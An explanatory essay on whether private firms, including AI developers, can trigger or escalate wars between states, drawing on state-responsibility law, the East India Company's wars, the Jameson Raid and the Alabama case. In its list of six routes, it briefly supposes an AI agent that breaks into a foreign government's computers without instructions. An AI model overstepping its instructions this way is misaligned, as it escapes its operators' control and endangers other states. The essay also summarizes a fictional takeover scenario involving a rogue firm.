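# Private AI developers as sources of conflict between states

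## What it would mean for a firm to cause a conflict between states

Wars between states usually begin with a government's decision, but private firms have sometimes contributed to them. Trading companies have kept armies and fought foreign rulers, shipyards have built warships for one side in a foreign war, and in recent wars satellite, cloud-computing and artificial intelligence (AI) firms have sold services that armies came to depend on. The question is whether such a firm, or a technology it controls, can start or worsen an armed conflict between states when no government ordered it to act.

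People now ask this about AI developers, the firms that train advanced AI models or build AI systems and decide how to release and restrict them. One reason is that private companies build the most capable systems, and a few of them also own much of the infrastructure those systems run on. Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure. She argues that companies in this position can coerce, influence or reward smaller states that are deciding whether to use force, for instance by withdrawing a service during a conflict or supporting a possible adversary. Her argument is mostly about what firms could do. She notes that researchers have seldom studied how governments reach such decisions, and that the existing studies are largely American.

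The other reason is that militaries buy the systems. In *Code of War*, an opinion piece from spring 2026, Bechrakis describes a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge blocked the label on March 26. Bechrakis also repeats reports that Claude supported operations linked to Iran. If those reports are right, a military was relying on a product whose seller wanted to limit how the military used it.

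### How far the state is involved

An act is without state direction if no government ordered it. That leaves a lot of room, since the government may still have licensed the act, put up with it, known nothing of it or banned it. An example of each degree:

- Ordered: a government tells a private group to carry out a particular mission abroad.
- Licensed: a state gives a railway company police powers, and the company's guards use them to detain a foreigner.
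- Tolerated: just after Iran's revolution of 1979, Revolutionary Guards ran immigration and customs checks at Tehran airport, and the new government, which must have known, did not object.
- Unknown: Stamford Raffles acquired Singapore for the British Empire in 1819 without authorization from London, which was months away by sea.
- Forbidden: a neutral government bans its shipyards from arming either side in a war, and one yard delivers a warship anyway.

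The examples of the railway company and the airport come from a United Nations volume of legal materials on state responsibility. The Singapore example comes from Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of territory that officers, officials and traders took for their countries without orders.

Real cases seldom sit at one point on this scale. One minister may know what the rest of the cabinet does not. A charter may allow a company to keep an army without specifying whom it may fight. Governments also have reasons to obscure their role. In May 1960 a group of Israelis seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires and later flew him to Israel. Argentina accused the Israeli government of complicity. Golda Meir, the foreign minister, neither admitted nor denied it and called the captors a "volunteer group", while the UN Security Council passed a resolution implying that Israel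 had at least known of the plan and consented. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that later wrote about the case, allowed that the captors may have been acting on Israel's instructions, which would put an act that Israel presented as private at the very top of the scale.

### Triggering and escalating

A firm triggers a conflict if the conflict would probably not have begun when it did without the firm's act. It escalates a conflict if a war already under way would probably have been less violent, spread over less territory or drawn in fewer parties without the firm's act.

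A firm can cause a war to start when it did even if the war would have come two years later anyway, though a reader may reasonably care less about such a case. In Anderson's account, Commodore George Lambert independently sparked the Second Anglo-Burmese War in 1852, when ministers in London waited about four months for a reply to any message. Lambert was a naval officer, not a businessman, but the same test applies. It depends not only on whether he acted alone but also on whether British officials in India had already been looking for a war with Burma. If they had, another incident might have triggered the war before the end of the year.

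When judging whether a firm escalated a conflict, the hard question is usually whether someone else would have supplied the same thing. Selling shells to an army changes very little if a rival would have sold it the same shells a week later, but it may keep the war going if nobody else could have supplied them. The answer is a probability that depends on what governments had planned and what else they could have bought.

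### Six routes

A firm's act can lead to a reaction between states in at least six ways.

1. The firm uses force itself. Its own soldiers or machines attack a foreign state, and that state hits back at the firm's home country.
2. The firm supplies a belligerent, meaning a state at war. The enemy blames the supplier's government, above all if that government has claimed neutrality, the legal position of a state that takes no part in a war and has duties towards both sides.
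3. The firm shapes what governments believe. It reports a threat, real or exaggerated, or publishes information about foreign forces, and a government acts on it.
4. The firm grants or withholds a service in war. An army has built its operations around a private network, and a decision by the company's managers changes what the army can do that day.
5. The firm becomes a target. A state attacks its buildings or satellites because of what they do for an enemy, and in doing so may hit the territory or citizens of a third country.
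6. The firm's systems act beyond their instructions. An AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps with little supervision, breaks into a foreign government's computers although nobody told it to, and the foreign government has to guess whether somebody did.

All six depend on how governments react, and many of them can fail at that point. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a set of invented stories about how AI might kill nearly everyone, includes one in which a robotics firm shoots down foreign spy drones at its plant and then attacks drone facilities in the foreign country without authorization. The firm's own government is outraged and sends the police, and the story turns to conflict between the two of them rather than the expected war between the two countries. The firm responds with a covert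 cyberattack on its government, partly to make it readier to attack the foreign state. The government traces the attack and uses military force against the firm, and fighting breaks out between companies and their own governments around the world. The story is not evidence of how likely any of this is, but the government's initial reaction is plausible, because a government that does not want a war has a strong reason to stop the firm.

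### Why a government may fail to stop the firm

The underlying difficulty is controlling someone who acts on your behalf, which social scientists call the principal-agent problem. The government is the principal, and the firm, or the officer on a distant frontier, is the agent. According to Anderson, the problem arises only when the agent knows things the principal does not and the two want different things.

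In the nineteenth century, distance kept ministers ignorant. When the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin to Russia in 1850, officials in Saint Petersburg had to wait at least five months for an answer to a letter. Michael Hicks Beach, the British colonial secretary, wrote of his representative in southern Africa, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph", shortly before the representative conquered Zululand in 1879. The telegraph helped a great deal, but the officer on the spot still wrote the reports ministers had to judge from, and he could ignore his orders. Thomas Bugeaud, a French commander in Algeria, advised burning instructions to avoid the temptation of reading them.

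Ministers and agents also wanted different things. Agents on the frontier saw a local danger or prize and wanted to act quickly, while ministers generally preferred to wait because they had to consider other great powers and their own voters. There was also moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear the consequences. The German trader Adolph Lüderitz took land in what is now Namibia without his government's authorization, and people in his position often had good reason to expect their government to back them.

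Governments had three remedies, none of which worked well. They could choose more obedient agents, but there were too many remote and unattractive posts to fill. They could punish the disobedient, but the public and the political class tended to rally behind a successful adventurer. They could watch their agents more closely, but this was too expensive to do in practice.

The gap in knowledge probably carries over to AI developers, since they know far more than their government customers about what their models can do. They also have investors and other clients to please. Distance does not carry over, because a ministry can reach a company's head office in a minute. Most of Anderson's agents were officers or officials, or private people with government orders and support, whereas a software company with customers in dozens of countries may not be anyone's agent in that sense. But the company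 has an agent problem of its own whenever it lets an AI system work unsupervised.

An agent who acts before the government can decide presents it with a fait accompli, which it must then accept or undo. Undoing it is hard because the country has already spent money or lost lives, politicians at home want to keep the gain, and a retreat looks like a humiliation. In Anderson's theory, whether the government accepts depends heavily on the risk of a clash with other powers. Anderson's *Push and Pull on the Periphery* reports that nearly 25 percent of the important cases of great-power expansion began without authorization, though taking territory is different from starting a war between states.

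The other way out is for the government to disavow the act by stating publicly that it neither committed nor supports it. Such a statement is easy to make, so a foreign government has good reason to wait and see whether a trial, compensation or a withdrawal follows. If voters regard the culprit as a hero, ministers will hesitate to punish him, and the foreign government will doubt that the disavowal was sincere.

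### When a private act counts as a state's

A government that suffers such an act has two problems, which people often confuse. Technical attribution means working out who carried out the act, such as whose ship or server it was. Legal attribution means deciding whether the act counts in law as the act of a state. The International Law Commission set out the rules for this in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, held in 2007 that Article 8 reflects customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The court did not decide whether Articles 5 and 11 also reflect customary law.

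A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, but private conduct is not attributed to it merely because the person is its citizen or the company has its seat there. The Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations volume alongside the court decisions, explains the exceptions.

Under Article 5, if a state's law empowers a company to exercise some governmental authority, the company's acts in that capacity count as the state's acts. For example, if the law gives a railway company police powers, the state is responsible for the company's arrests but not for its ticket sales. The Commission calls this a narrow category. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if the company exceeded its powers or disobeyed instructions, and it cannot escape responsibility by having other officials disown the act.

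Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct at issue. The leading case is the Court's 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which concerned the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court held the United States responsible for financing, training and equipping the contras and for helping them select targets. It refused to treat the contras' own abuses in general as American acts, because Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

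In its 1999 Tadić judgment, the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, under which an organized armed group's acts count as a state's if the state has "overall control" of the group. In 2007, in a case about the massacres at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility and required that the state have effective control of each operation or have given instructions for it. A state's ownership of a company also does not make the company's conduct the state's, unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. It would therefore be odd if merely buying from an AI developer made the developer's conduct the state's.

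Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if the state later adopts it as its own. In 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and held its staff. The seizure was not at first attributable to Iran, although Iran was at fault for failing to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved the occupation and decided to continue it, the Court treated it as an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone is not normally enough for adoption. Iran's earlier fault shows that a state can be liable even when the private conduct is not attributed to it. Its duty of due diligence requires it to take reasonable care that nobody uses its territory to harm other states.

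### The same act in five versions

Suppose a security firm in country A uses an AI agent to shut down country B's railway signals for one night, while B is moving troops towards the border.

In one version, the firm's managers decide on the shutdown alone, because criminals in B have been robbing their customers, and the act is private. In a second, A's defence ministry has paid for the agent, trained the staff and handed over a general survey of B's infrastructure, but the firm chooses the railway as the target and decides when to act. Under the Nicaragua test, the shutdown is probably still private, although A is responsible for the help it gave. The third version is the same as the second, except that an official telephones the firm and asks it to shut down the railway that night. This makes the shutdown A's act under Article 8.

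Or suppose that A's parliament had given the firm public authority to defend the country's networks but had forbidden it to touch anything abroad. If the firm shuts down the signals while doing that work, A is responsible despite the ban. (A law that merely let any company hit back at intruders would not have this effect, since Article 5 does not cover a general permission for self-defence.) This case is at the "forbidden" end of the scale but still counts as a state act, while the heavily subsidized one probably does not.

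In the last version, nobody in A's government knew about the shutdown beforehand. The next morning, A's president praises the firm, but praise alone does not make the shutdown an act of A. By that afternoon he has told the firm to keep the signals off until B's troops go home, which does make it an act of A.

B's investigators may find the same evidence in all five versions: commands from the firm's servers in A. They can be right about where the commands came from and still not know whether anyone made the telephone call. B's generals may not wait to find out while their trains are stopped. If they assume the call was made and open fire, the firm has triggered a war, unless B was sending those troops to invade anyway.

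## Companies with their own armies: the East India Company's war of 1686–90 and the Jameson Raid

Two British companies used their own troops to attack foreign states. In 1686 the East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire, the dominant power in India. At the end of 1895 men of the British South Africa Company invaded the Transvaal, a republic of Dutch-speaking settlers (Boers) in southern Africa. Both were chartered companies, private firms to which the Crown had granted commercial privileges and rights to govern and fight. Both attacks failed, and historians still argue about the British government's part in each.

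### What a charter allowed

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600, giving it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Over the following decades it acquired forts, troops and the power to make war and peace in its region. Charles II had acquired Bombay through his marriage to a Portuguese princess but found it expensive to keep, so in 1668 he leased it to the Company for £10 a year. In 1685 an English court upheld the monopoly, ruling that the Crown could regulate trade with non-Christian countries as it saw fit. McCord (2026), in *The Imperial State, Politics, and the Transformation of Bombay c.1665-1750*, quotes the directors telling their staff in 1685 that they were no longer "mere merchants" but had charge of "the political government of the English colonies in India".

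The British South Africa Company's charter of 1889 followed the East India Company's model. It allowed the new company to acquire, govern and develop land north of the Transvaal, and in 1893 the company's troops fought a war there against the Ndebele kingdom.

A company with an army did not necessarily want to use it. As late as 1681, the East India Company's directors held that all war was "contrary to our constitution as well as our interest". Sir Thomas Roe, whom the Company had financed as ambassador to the Mughal court, had observed long before that the Portuguese never profited from the Indies because they spent the money on soldiers.

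The voyage to India was too long for London to supervise a war there. Two Company employees wrote a letter at Surat, the main port of western India, on 25 December 1687. It reached London on 21 July 1688, almost seven months later, and a reply would have taken about as long. In June 1688 the Company announced in the *London Gazette* that it had won its war with the Mughals. Eight months later, a Mughal force landed at Bombay.

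The directors also had trouble controlling their own men. From October 1685 they told their chief officer in western India, John Child, to move to Bombay and fortify it. He moved in the spring of 1687 but never built the defences. Ministers who wanted to restrain the Company would have had to work through directors whose own officers did not always follow orders.

### The war with the Mughal Empire

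The man behind the war was Sir Josiah Child, who was not related to John. He had made a fortune supplying the navy, and by the end of 1675 he was the Company's largest investor. As its governor in the mid-1680s, he wanted a chain of fortified ports where the Company would answer to no local ruler. He believed, according to McCord, that one nation could gain from trade only at another's expense, and he modelled his plan on the Dutch forts in Asia. The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb stood to lose customs revenue and authority in any port where Child succeeded.

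The Company also had grievances. In Bengal, its richest market, it complained that the Mughal viceroy charged high duties and restricted its employees' movements. At Surat it had been paying 3.5 percent on its goods and wanted to go back to 2 percent. It resented the port officials for searching the English down to their shirts while they let the French, Dutch and Danes through. The directors wrote to Aurangzeb on 31 March 1686 with their complaints and asked him to restore peace, but their secret orders for war in Bengal are dated 14 January, eleven weeks before the letter.

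Those orders told Job Charnock, the chief agent in Bengal, to move the English there onto ships, seize Mughal vessels and then capture the port of Chittagong. In the west, the Company's captains were to bring any Mughal ship they met to Bombay, but to take none of its cargo until it was clear that there was a war. The directors reminded their staff in Bombay that they were merchants and could not make a living from a long war.

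The campaign went wrong almost at once. Ten ships sailed from England with six companies of infantry, but three of the ships never arrived. History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* notes that the force had no officer above the rank of lieutenant, so merchants took the senior commands. Fighting broke out in October 1686 at Hugli, a river port well within reach of the viceroy's army, before Charnock had gone near Chittagong. History Today describes a planned surprise assault, but McCord, who works from the agents' letters, describes bad temper and street skirmishes that got out of hand after the ships arrived. Charnock's ships then fired on the town for most of a day. The fighting killed 60 Bengalis, and between 400 and 500 houses burned.

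Charnock withdrew down the river to a fever-ridden island, where he lost most of his surviving men. He was negotiating a compromise when Captain Heath arrived from England with fresh ships and 160 soldiers. Heath bombarded the town of Balasore, judged Chittagong too strong to attack and evacuated the English to Madras. The Company's council at Madras had opposed the war from early on, warning that Aurangzeb was campaigning in southern India with his main army and that the Company's quarrel in Bengal might draw his attention.

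In the west, John Child held captured Indian ships in Bombay harbour and in October 1687 sent the governor of Surat 35 demands. He wanted the extra duty repaid, a waterside warehouse like the one the Dutch had, and the debts of defaulting merchants covered by the Mughal treasury. Several demands concerned other English people, including one that the governor hand over every Englishman and Englishwoman in Surat, among them George Bowcher, a private trader who had defied the Company's monopoly. Nothing suggests that the English state needed a war for any of this.

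Aurangzeb had paid little attention to the Company until then. Child's interference with ships carrying pilgrims bound for Mecca offended him, and the attack on Balasore enraged him. On 15 February 1689 Sidi Yakut Khan, a naval commander whom the Mughals paid to protect their shipping, landed on Bombay island and within days held most of it. The Company's militia ran away and its remaining soldiers retreated to the fort.

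It is not certain that the emperor ordered the siege. Farooqui, in *When Mughals stopped East India Company’s Chittagong invasion, siege on Bombay*, writes that the imperial authorities did. But George Weldon, who negotiated for the Company, said afterwards that Yakut Khan had acted on his own initiative because he knew how weak Bombay was. Alexander Hamilton, another contemporary, blamed John Child for seizing Yakut Khan's supply boats against the advice of most of his council. Hamilton was allied with the private traders and hostile to Child, and McCord finds no mention of such a seizure in the surviving letters. If Weldon was right, neither commander at Bombay was simply carrying out his superiors' orders.

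Estimates of troop numbers and deaths in this war vary widely, and some are unreliable. James Hilton, a Company soldier who kept a diary of the siege, put the landing force at 6,000. John Stevens, an Englishman whom Yakut Khan's men captured and who then served in their camp, estimated 14,000 later that year, and History Today gives 20,000. Some reference tables list 980,000 men and 30,000 war elephants on the Mughal side, which is at best a guess at everyone the emperor could have called on anywhere in India. The same tables put English deaths at Bombay at about 2,000, whereas History Today gives 104 killed, 130 wounded and 116 deserters on the Company's side. The lower figure is precise enough to have come from a list, but the two may count different people, since the fort was full of civilians and disease was killing soldiers throughout.

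In December 1688 John Child wrote that he would sooner die than accept a bare peace. A year later he and his council wanted peace "on any terms". They had not paid their Indian soldiers for four months, and they had heard that William of Orange had driven James II, the Company's patron, from the throne. Child died on 4 February 1690, just before the emperor's decree.

The decree of February 1690 let the Company trade again as it had before the war. In return it had to admit its guilt, pay a fine and accept Child's permanent removal from India. History Today puts the fine at 150,000 rupees, then about £15,000. McCord found that the Company had to pay 195,000 rupees into the treasury at Surat and feared claims from individual merchants for another 35,000 to 150,000. Charnock had estimated in 1686 that three years of conflicts with the Mughals had already cost the Company £620,000, far more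 than either sum.

### How far James II approved

Child and two other directors signed the orders of January 1686, and McCord reports that James II specifically approved them through his secretary of state. History Today says that the flotilla carried a royal commission. John Child held another, which Charles II had given him as captain general and admiral of the Company's forces. Farooqui also writes that the directors acted with the king's sanction. Nathaniel Tench, one of the directors, argued in 1690 that the war could not have been illegal because the king had approved it. Tench was defending himself, but he had little reason to invent the approval, since James was in exile by then and his name was a liability in London.

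The Company also influenced the Crown. In 1682 Josiah Child persuaded the shareholders to give Charles II 10,000 guineas and a smaller sum to his brother, the future James II. The gifts became annual. James also depended on loans from the Company, which gave him a reason to grant what it asked.

Historians disagree about whose war it was. In McCord's summary, Philip Stern treats the Company as a kind of state in its own right and the war as a defence of its rights and reputation, while Steve Pincus and James Vaughn tie it to James's belief in unlimited royal power and to a programme of territorial empire. McCord mostly agrees with Pincus and Vaughn about the leaders' motives. She adds that the Company's employees were divided, as the letters from Madras show.

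The documents are consistent with a war that the Company planned and the king authorized. Nobody in government seems to have proposed it, and James had no quarrel of his own with Aurangzeb that would have led to war. In that sense the Company triggered it. But the king approved the particular orders before the ships sailed, which goes well beyond granting a charter and letting the Company act as it chose, and is close to giving the order himself. The war is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when its government has no part in the decision, but better evidence of how little a government could control once it had agreed. Heath's bombardment wrecked an ongoing negotiation, and no one in London could have known of it in time to stop him.

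### A second war, with Siam

The Company was fighting Siam (now Thailand) at the same time. An Englishman named Samuel White ran the harbour at Mergui, a Siamese port on the Bay of Bengal. He had a private grievance against the Indian kingdom of Golconda and used Siamese ships to raid its shipping. Constantine Phaulkon, the Greek who directed Siam's foreign policy, ordered him to stop, but White made excuses and carried on. Golconda blamed the Company because White was English, while the Company blamed Siam, which employed him as an official.

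In 1687 the Company's council at Madras sent two warships to Mergui under Anthony Weltden. They carried a royal order forbidding English subjects to serve on foreign ships in eastern waters. Weltden was to take the Englishmen away and hold all shipping in the port until the king of Siam paid £65,000 in damages. On the night of 14 June the Siamese attacked, sank one of the ships and killed many of the English ashore. Siam declared war in August, naming the East India Company as its enemy. White later claimed that the Company's men had promised 60 days for negotiation and started plundering within a week, though he was defending himself against charges of piracy. (History Today places the attack on Mergui in 1688, but White was already back in London publishing his complaints that year.)

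James II did order part of this war. When he learned that a French expedition was on its way to occupy Mergui, he told the Company to seize the port. His order reached Madras in August, two months after the fighting had begun. The council sent a frigate, but a French governor had already arrived, and the enemy captured the ship when it sailed in on 22 September. Phaulkon had offered Mergui to France partly to end White's raids, so one harbourmaster's feud had helped to bring in a third power. There was little more fighting. A revolution in Siam in 1688 superseded the dispute, nobody signed a peace treaty, and Siam kept its ports closed to the Company's ships until 1708.

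### The Jameson Raid

By 1895 a message from southern Africa could reach London by telegraph, so distance no longer explains why the British South Africa Company's troops could invade a neighbouring state. Cecil Rhodes, who ran the company, was also prime minister of the Cape Colony, the largest British colony in the region. He had large mining interests and wanted to bring the Boer republics into a federation under British control.

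The Transvaal had become the richest state in southern Africa after prospectors found huge gold deposits there in the 1880s. Foreign workers, most of them British, came in such numbers that they outnumbered the Boer men by roughly two to one. President Paul Kruger's government taxed the mines heavily and made the newcomers wait years for the vote, because it feared they would use it to bring the republic into the British Empire. In the autumn of 1895 Kruger closed the river crossings that Cape traders used to avoid high Transvaal railway charges, and he reopened them only after a confrontation with the Cape and British governments.

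Rhodes planned a rising in Johannesburg, the centre of the goldfields. The foreigners there would revolt and seize the Boer arsenal at Pretoria, and a company force waiting at the border would ride in to "restore order". He later told the journalist W. T. Stead that the foreigners were going to overthrow Kruger anyway, and that without Rhodes's involvement they would set up a republic hostile to Britain. Such reasoning can persuade a man in office to run a private war, though it was also a convenient explanation for Rhodes to give after the event.

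Leander Starr Jameson, the company's administrator in Matabeleland (now part of Zimbabwe), commanded about 600 men. Around 400 were company mounted police, and the rest were volunteers. Counts of their weapons range from eight to sixteen machine guns and from three to eleven light field guns. The leaders in Johannesburg could not agree on what sort of government they wanted, and they asked Jameson to wait.

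Jameson decided that an invasion would force them to act. On 28 December he telegraphed Rhodes, "Unless I hear definitely to the contrary, shall leave to-morrow evening". The message was delayed and arrived on the morning of the 29th with a second one announcing that he was going that night. His men then cut the telegraph line to Cape Town, so nobody could recall him. They also meant to cut the line to Pretoria but cut a fence by mistake, and the Boers followed the column from the moment it crossed the border.

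Boer forces blocked the road at Krugersdorp on 1 January 1896. The raiders tried to go round them during the night, found a larger force with artillery waiting at Doornkop in the morning, and surrendered. The usual count is 18 raiders killed and 40 wounded, and 4 Boers killed and 5 wounded. No rising took place in Johannesburg.

Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, disavowed the raid while it was still going on. "If this succeeds it will ruin me," he said as he hurried back to London. He ordered Sir Hercules Robinson, the governor at the Cape, to repudiate Jameson and had British colonists told not to help him. He also warned Rhodes that the company could lose its charter.

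### The Kaiser's telegram

Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany heard about the raid on 31 December. He approved plans to send a cruiser to Delagoa Bay, on the coast of Portuguese East Africa, and 50 marines to Pretoria to protect Germans there. At a meeting the next day, he was so violent towards his minister of war that the minister wondered whether the Kaiser was entirely normal.

On 3 January Wilhelm sent Kruger a telegram congratulating him on repelling the raiders "without the help of friendly powers". Many people in Britain read the phrase to mean that Germany would have helped if Kruger had asked, and might do so another time. The British press and public were furious, and relations between Britain and Germany worsened. Newspapers and London society treated Jameson as a hero.

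So a company's raid had set two great powers, Britain and Germany, against each other within five days of the first troops crossing the border, though it did not bring them close to war. It is hard to say how much of their later hostility goes back to the telegram, since the two governments had other reasons to distrust each other. Wilhelm also chose the telegram's wording himself, and could have congratulated Kruger without mentioning friendly powers.

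### What Chamberlain knew

Chamberlain condemned the raid, although he had earlier approved Rhodes's plan to send armed help if Johannesburg rose. He may have seen no contradiction, because Johannesburg had not risen and Jameson was therefore invading a country at peace rather than aiding a revolt. Chamberlain's attempt to stop the column is consistent with this reading, but he would also have had reason to stop it if he had encouraged the plot and could see that it was about to fail.

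A parliamentary committee investigated and did not blame Chamberlain or Robinson, but it found Sir Graham Bower, one of Robinson's officials, guilty of complicity. Bower lost his position at the Cape and took a lesser post in Mauritius. In an account not published until 2002, he wrote that both his superiors had been closely involved in encouraging the conspirators. He accused Chamberlain of "brazen lying" to Parliament and of what amounted to forging documents for the inquiry. He said he had kept silent because he had given Rhodes his word and because he believed the truth would endanger the peace of Europe.

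Bower was bitter about being made a scapegoat, so his account is not neutral. But he was in a position to know, and his account fits what Chamberlain had approved beforehand. Most likely, Chamberlain knew a company force was waiting for a rising and wanted the rising to succeed, but did not order Jameson to ride when he did. If so, the raid itself was undirected, although a British minister had agreed to the plan it came from.

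### How much the raid contributed to the war of 1899

Britain and the two Boer republics went to war in October 1899. Jan Smuts, a Boer leader, wrote in 1906 that the raid had been "the real declaration of war", despite the four years of truce that followed. Much evidence supports his view. The Transvaal began importing large quantities of arms and in 1897 allied with the Orange Free State, the other Boer republic. After the raid, Boers had good reason to think that British talk about the foreigners' right to vote was a cover for annexation.

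The argument against giving the raid so much weight is that the quarrel was older. Britain already wanted the Transvaal in a federation, gold had made the republic a serious rival, and the two sides had confronted each other over the river crossings two months before the raid. Later decisions also mattered. In 1897 Britain sent out Alfred Milner as high commissioner, and his uncompromising policy helped bring on the war. Chamberlain saw the Transvaal's hostility as an opportunity to annex the republics.

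The raid probably made a settlement much harder to reach, because Kruger could no longer assume that Britain would keep its promises and had armed the Transvaal accordingly. It did not set the date of the war of 1899, which began three years and nine months later, and both governments had chances to settle in between. Milner and Chamberlain might well have pressed the Transvaal as hard without the raid, since what they wanted did not depend on it, but they would have faced a less well-armed republic, perhaps one without an ally.

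The raid more clearly helped cause a war inside the company's own territory. Jameson had taken so many police to the Transvaal that he left Matabeleland almost undefended. The Ndebele, who already resented company rule, rose in March 1896, and the Shona soon joined them. The rebels killed hundreds of settlers in the first weeks, and the fighting lasted until October 1897.

### Who paid and who was punished

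The East India Company paid its fine to the Mughals and still owed money to Surat merchants years later. The British South Africa Company paid the Transvaal almost £1 million in compensation for the raid. John Child died a few weeks before he would have lost his post. Rhodes had to resign as prime minister of the Cape and from the British South Africa Company's board. A British court sentenced Jameson to 15 months in prison, but he became prime minister of the Cape in 1904 and a baronet in 1911. A Transvaal court sentenced leaders of the Johannesburg conspiracy to death, but Kruger's government later released them in return for heavy fines. The British South Africa Company kept its charter and governed what became Southern Rhodesia until 1923.

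The East India Company suffered more at home than it had in India. Critics in London blamed it for ruining the Asian trade, and in 1691, 343 merchants petitioned Parliament to replace it with a new company. It held on for some years, partly through bribery, but in 1698 Parliament authorized a rival company, ending its monopoly. Few of its troubles came from relations between the two governments. Aurangzeb did not need an apology from the king of England, because the Company's goods, staff and customers were in ports he could close. He treated the Company as the offender and let it back in once it had submitted.

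Kruger had no comparable hold over the British South Africa Company. He could imprison the raiders and demand money, but the company's territory lay outside his reach and its head had been governing the neighboring colony. He also could not put much trust in London's disavowal while the British public was cheering Jameson. The raid had failed, but a larger, better-organized one might follow. Kruger's government therefore prepared for war with Britain, regardless of who was legally responsible for Jameson's column.

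## A private shipyard and the Alabama dispute, 1862–72

In 1862 Laird Brothers, a private shipbuilder with no charter or soldiers, built the warship *Alabama* at Birkenhead, near Liverpool. The ship was for the Confederacy, the eleven southern states fighting to leave the United States. Britain had declared itself neutral in that war on 13 May 1861. The *Alabama* did so much harm to American trade that the British and American governments quarrelled over her for ten years, and two more ships from the same yard led to talk of war in 1863.

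### How the Confederacy disguised the order

The Confederacy had no navy and could not build one at home. James Bulloch, its chief naval agent in Liverpool, relied on English lawyers' reading of the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819, which forbade British subjects to equip, furnish, fit out or arm a ship for a foreign state at war but did not mention building one. According to *The Laird Rams*, a chapter of the historian E. D. Adams's 1925 study of Britain and the American Civil War, the lawyers advised that a private yard could build even an obvious warship if the buyer concealed who owned it, put no weapons aboard and enlisted no crew in British waters.

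Bulloch therefore split the order. Laird built the hull as number 290, and the ship was named *Enrica* to support a story that it was for the Italian government. Its guns and ammunition left Britain in other ships, which met it off Terceira in the Portuguese Azores. On 24 August 1862 it became the *Alabama*, under Captain Raphael Semmes, with a mostly British crew. Bulloch later wrote that he had never broken British neutrality law.

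### Five weeks in the summer of 1862

Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, began protesting about hull 290 in June. The foreign secretary, Lord Russell, already had an example of this kind of deception. In March the steamer *Oreto* had left Liverpool, supposedly for Palermo and Jamaica, and three months later it was being fitted out at Nassau in the Bahamas as the Confederate warship *Florida*.

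Customs officers in Liverpool had free access to Laird's yard. Their surveyor reported that the new ship was plainly a warship and that the builders would not discuss her destination. The customs commissioners saw no grounds to detain her, because British officials thought the Act required proof of an offence before they could seize a ship. If the buyer kept his secret, that proof would appear only after she had sailed. *Swords into Plowshares* (Park, 2021) says the shipbuilders also gave Russell false information.

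Thomas Dudley, the American consul in Liverpool, therefore gathered copies of Confederate agents' letters and sworn statements from sailors they had recruited as proof. Adams sent this proof to Russell, along with an opinion by Robert Collier, an eminent barrister, that the Act would be "little better than a dead letter" if the government did not enforce it now. The law officers, who advised the government on legal matters, took longer. Some of the papers had gone to Sir John Harding, who had suffered a mental breakdown, and they lay at his house for several days. His two colleagues then advised seizure, and on 31 July the government telegraphed the ports to stop the ship.

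The ship had left Liverpool on 28 July (the 29th in some accounts), supposedly on a trial run, with music and guests on board. Bulloch had hurried it out because he knew the government might detain it. Adams was convinced that someone had leaked the government's intention. Russell complained of a rumour that he had given the warning, and suspicion later fell on Victor Buckley, a young Foreign Office clerk. Even if a clerk did give a warning, that would not show that the cabinet wanted the ship to escape.

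### What the Alabama did

In two years the *Alabama* captured about 60 merchant ships and whalers, from the Atlantic to the South China Sea. Semmes would approach under a British flag, take the coal and stores he wanted, and burn or sink the ship. A Union warship, the *Kearsarge*, sank the *Alabama* off Cherbourg on 19 June 1864.

Fear of the *Alabama* probably cost American shipping more than her captures did. Harrison (2022), in *Modern international arbitration*, notes that owners had to pay higher insurance premiums and lay up vessels because of the Confederate raiders. Many owners moved their ships to the British or another foreign register, a transfer that *The Laird Rams* calls "almost wholesale". In March 1863 the New York Chamber of Commerce complained that American merchant ships could no longer get cargoes, and declared that even war with England would be better, since the ships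 could then attack British trade.

The *Alabama* escalated the Civil War by carrying it into distant oceans, though one raider could do little to affect who won. Americans blamed Britain because the ship was British-built and carried British guns and sailors. Many also believed that the British government had deliberately let it sail.

### The Laird rams

Laird had contracted in the summer of 1862 to build Bulloch two much more dangerous ships. Each was to be 230 feet long, with four and a half inches of iron armour and a seven-foot iron spike on the bow, about three feet below the waterline. The spike could sink the wooden ships the North was using to blockade southern ports, though it would have been almost useless in an ordinary sea battle. American newspapers called the ships "floating fortresses" that could attack undefended cities.

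William Seward, the US secretary of state, wanted to frighten Britain without starting a war, because one would probably have secured southern independence. In March 1863 Congress let the president issue letters of marque, licences for private ships to capture enemy vessels. The official purpose was to hunt ships like the *Alabama* and help maintain the blockade. But the Confederacy had almost no merchant ships to catch, and Seward hinted that the hunt might "incidentally and indirectly" affect neutral trade. Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, protested vigorously and implied that war must follow. The United States was responding to a private shipyard's work by threatening to license hundreds of private captains, any of whom might have provoked Britain by stopping one of its ships.

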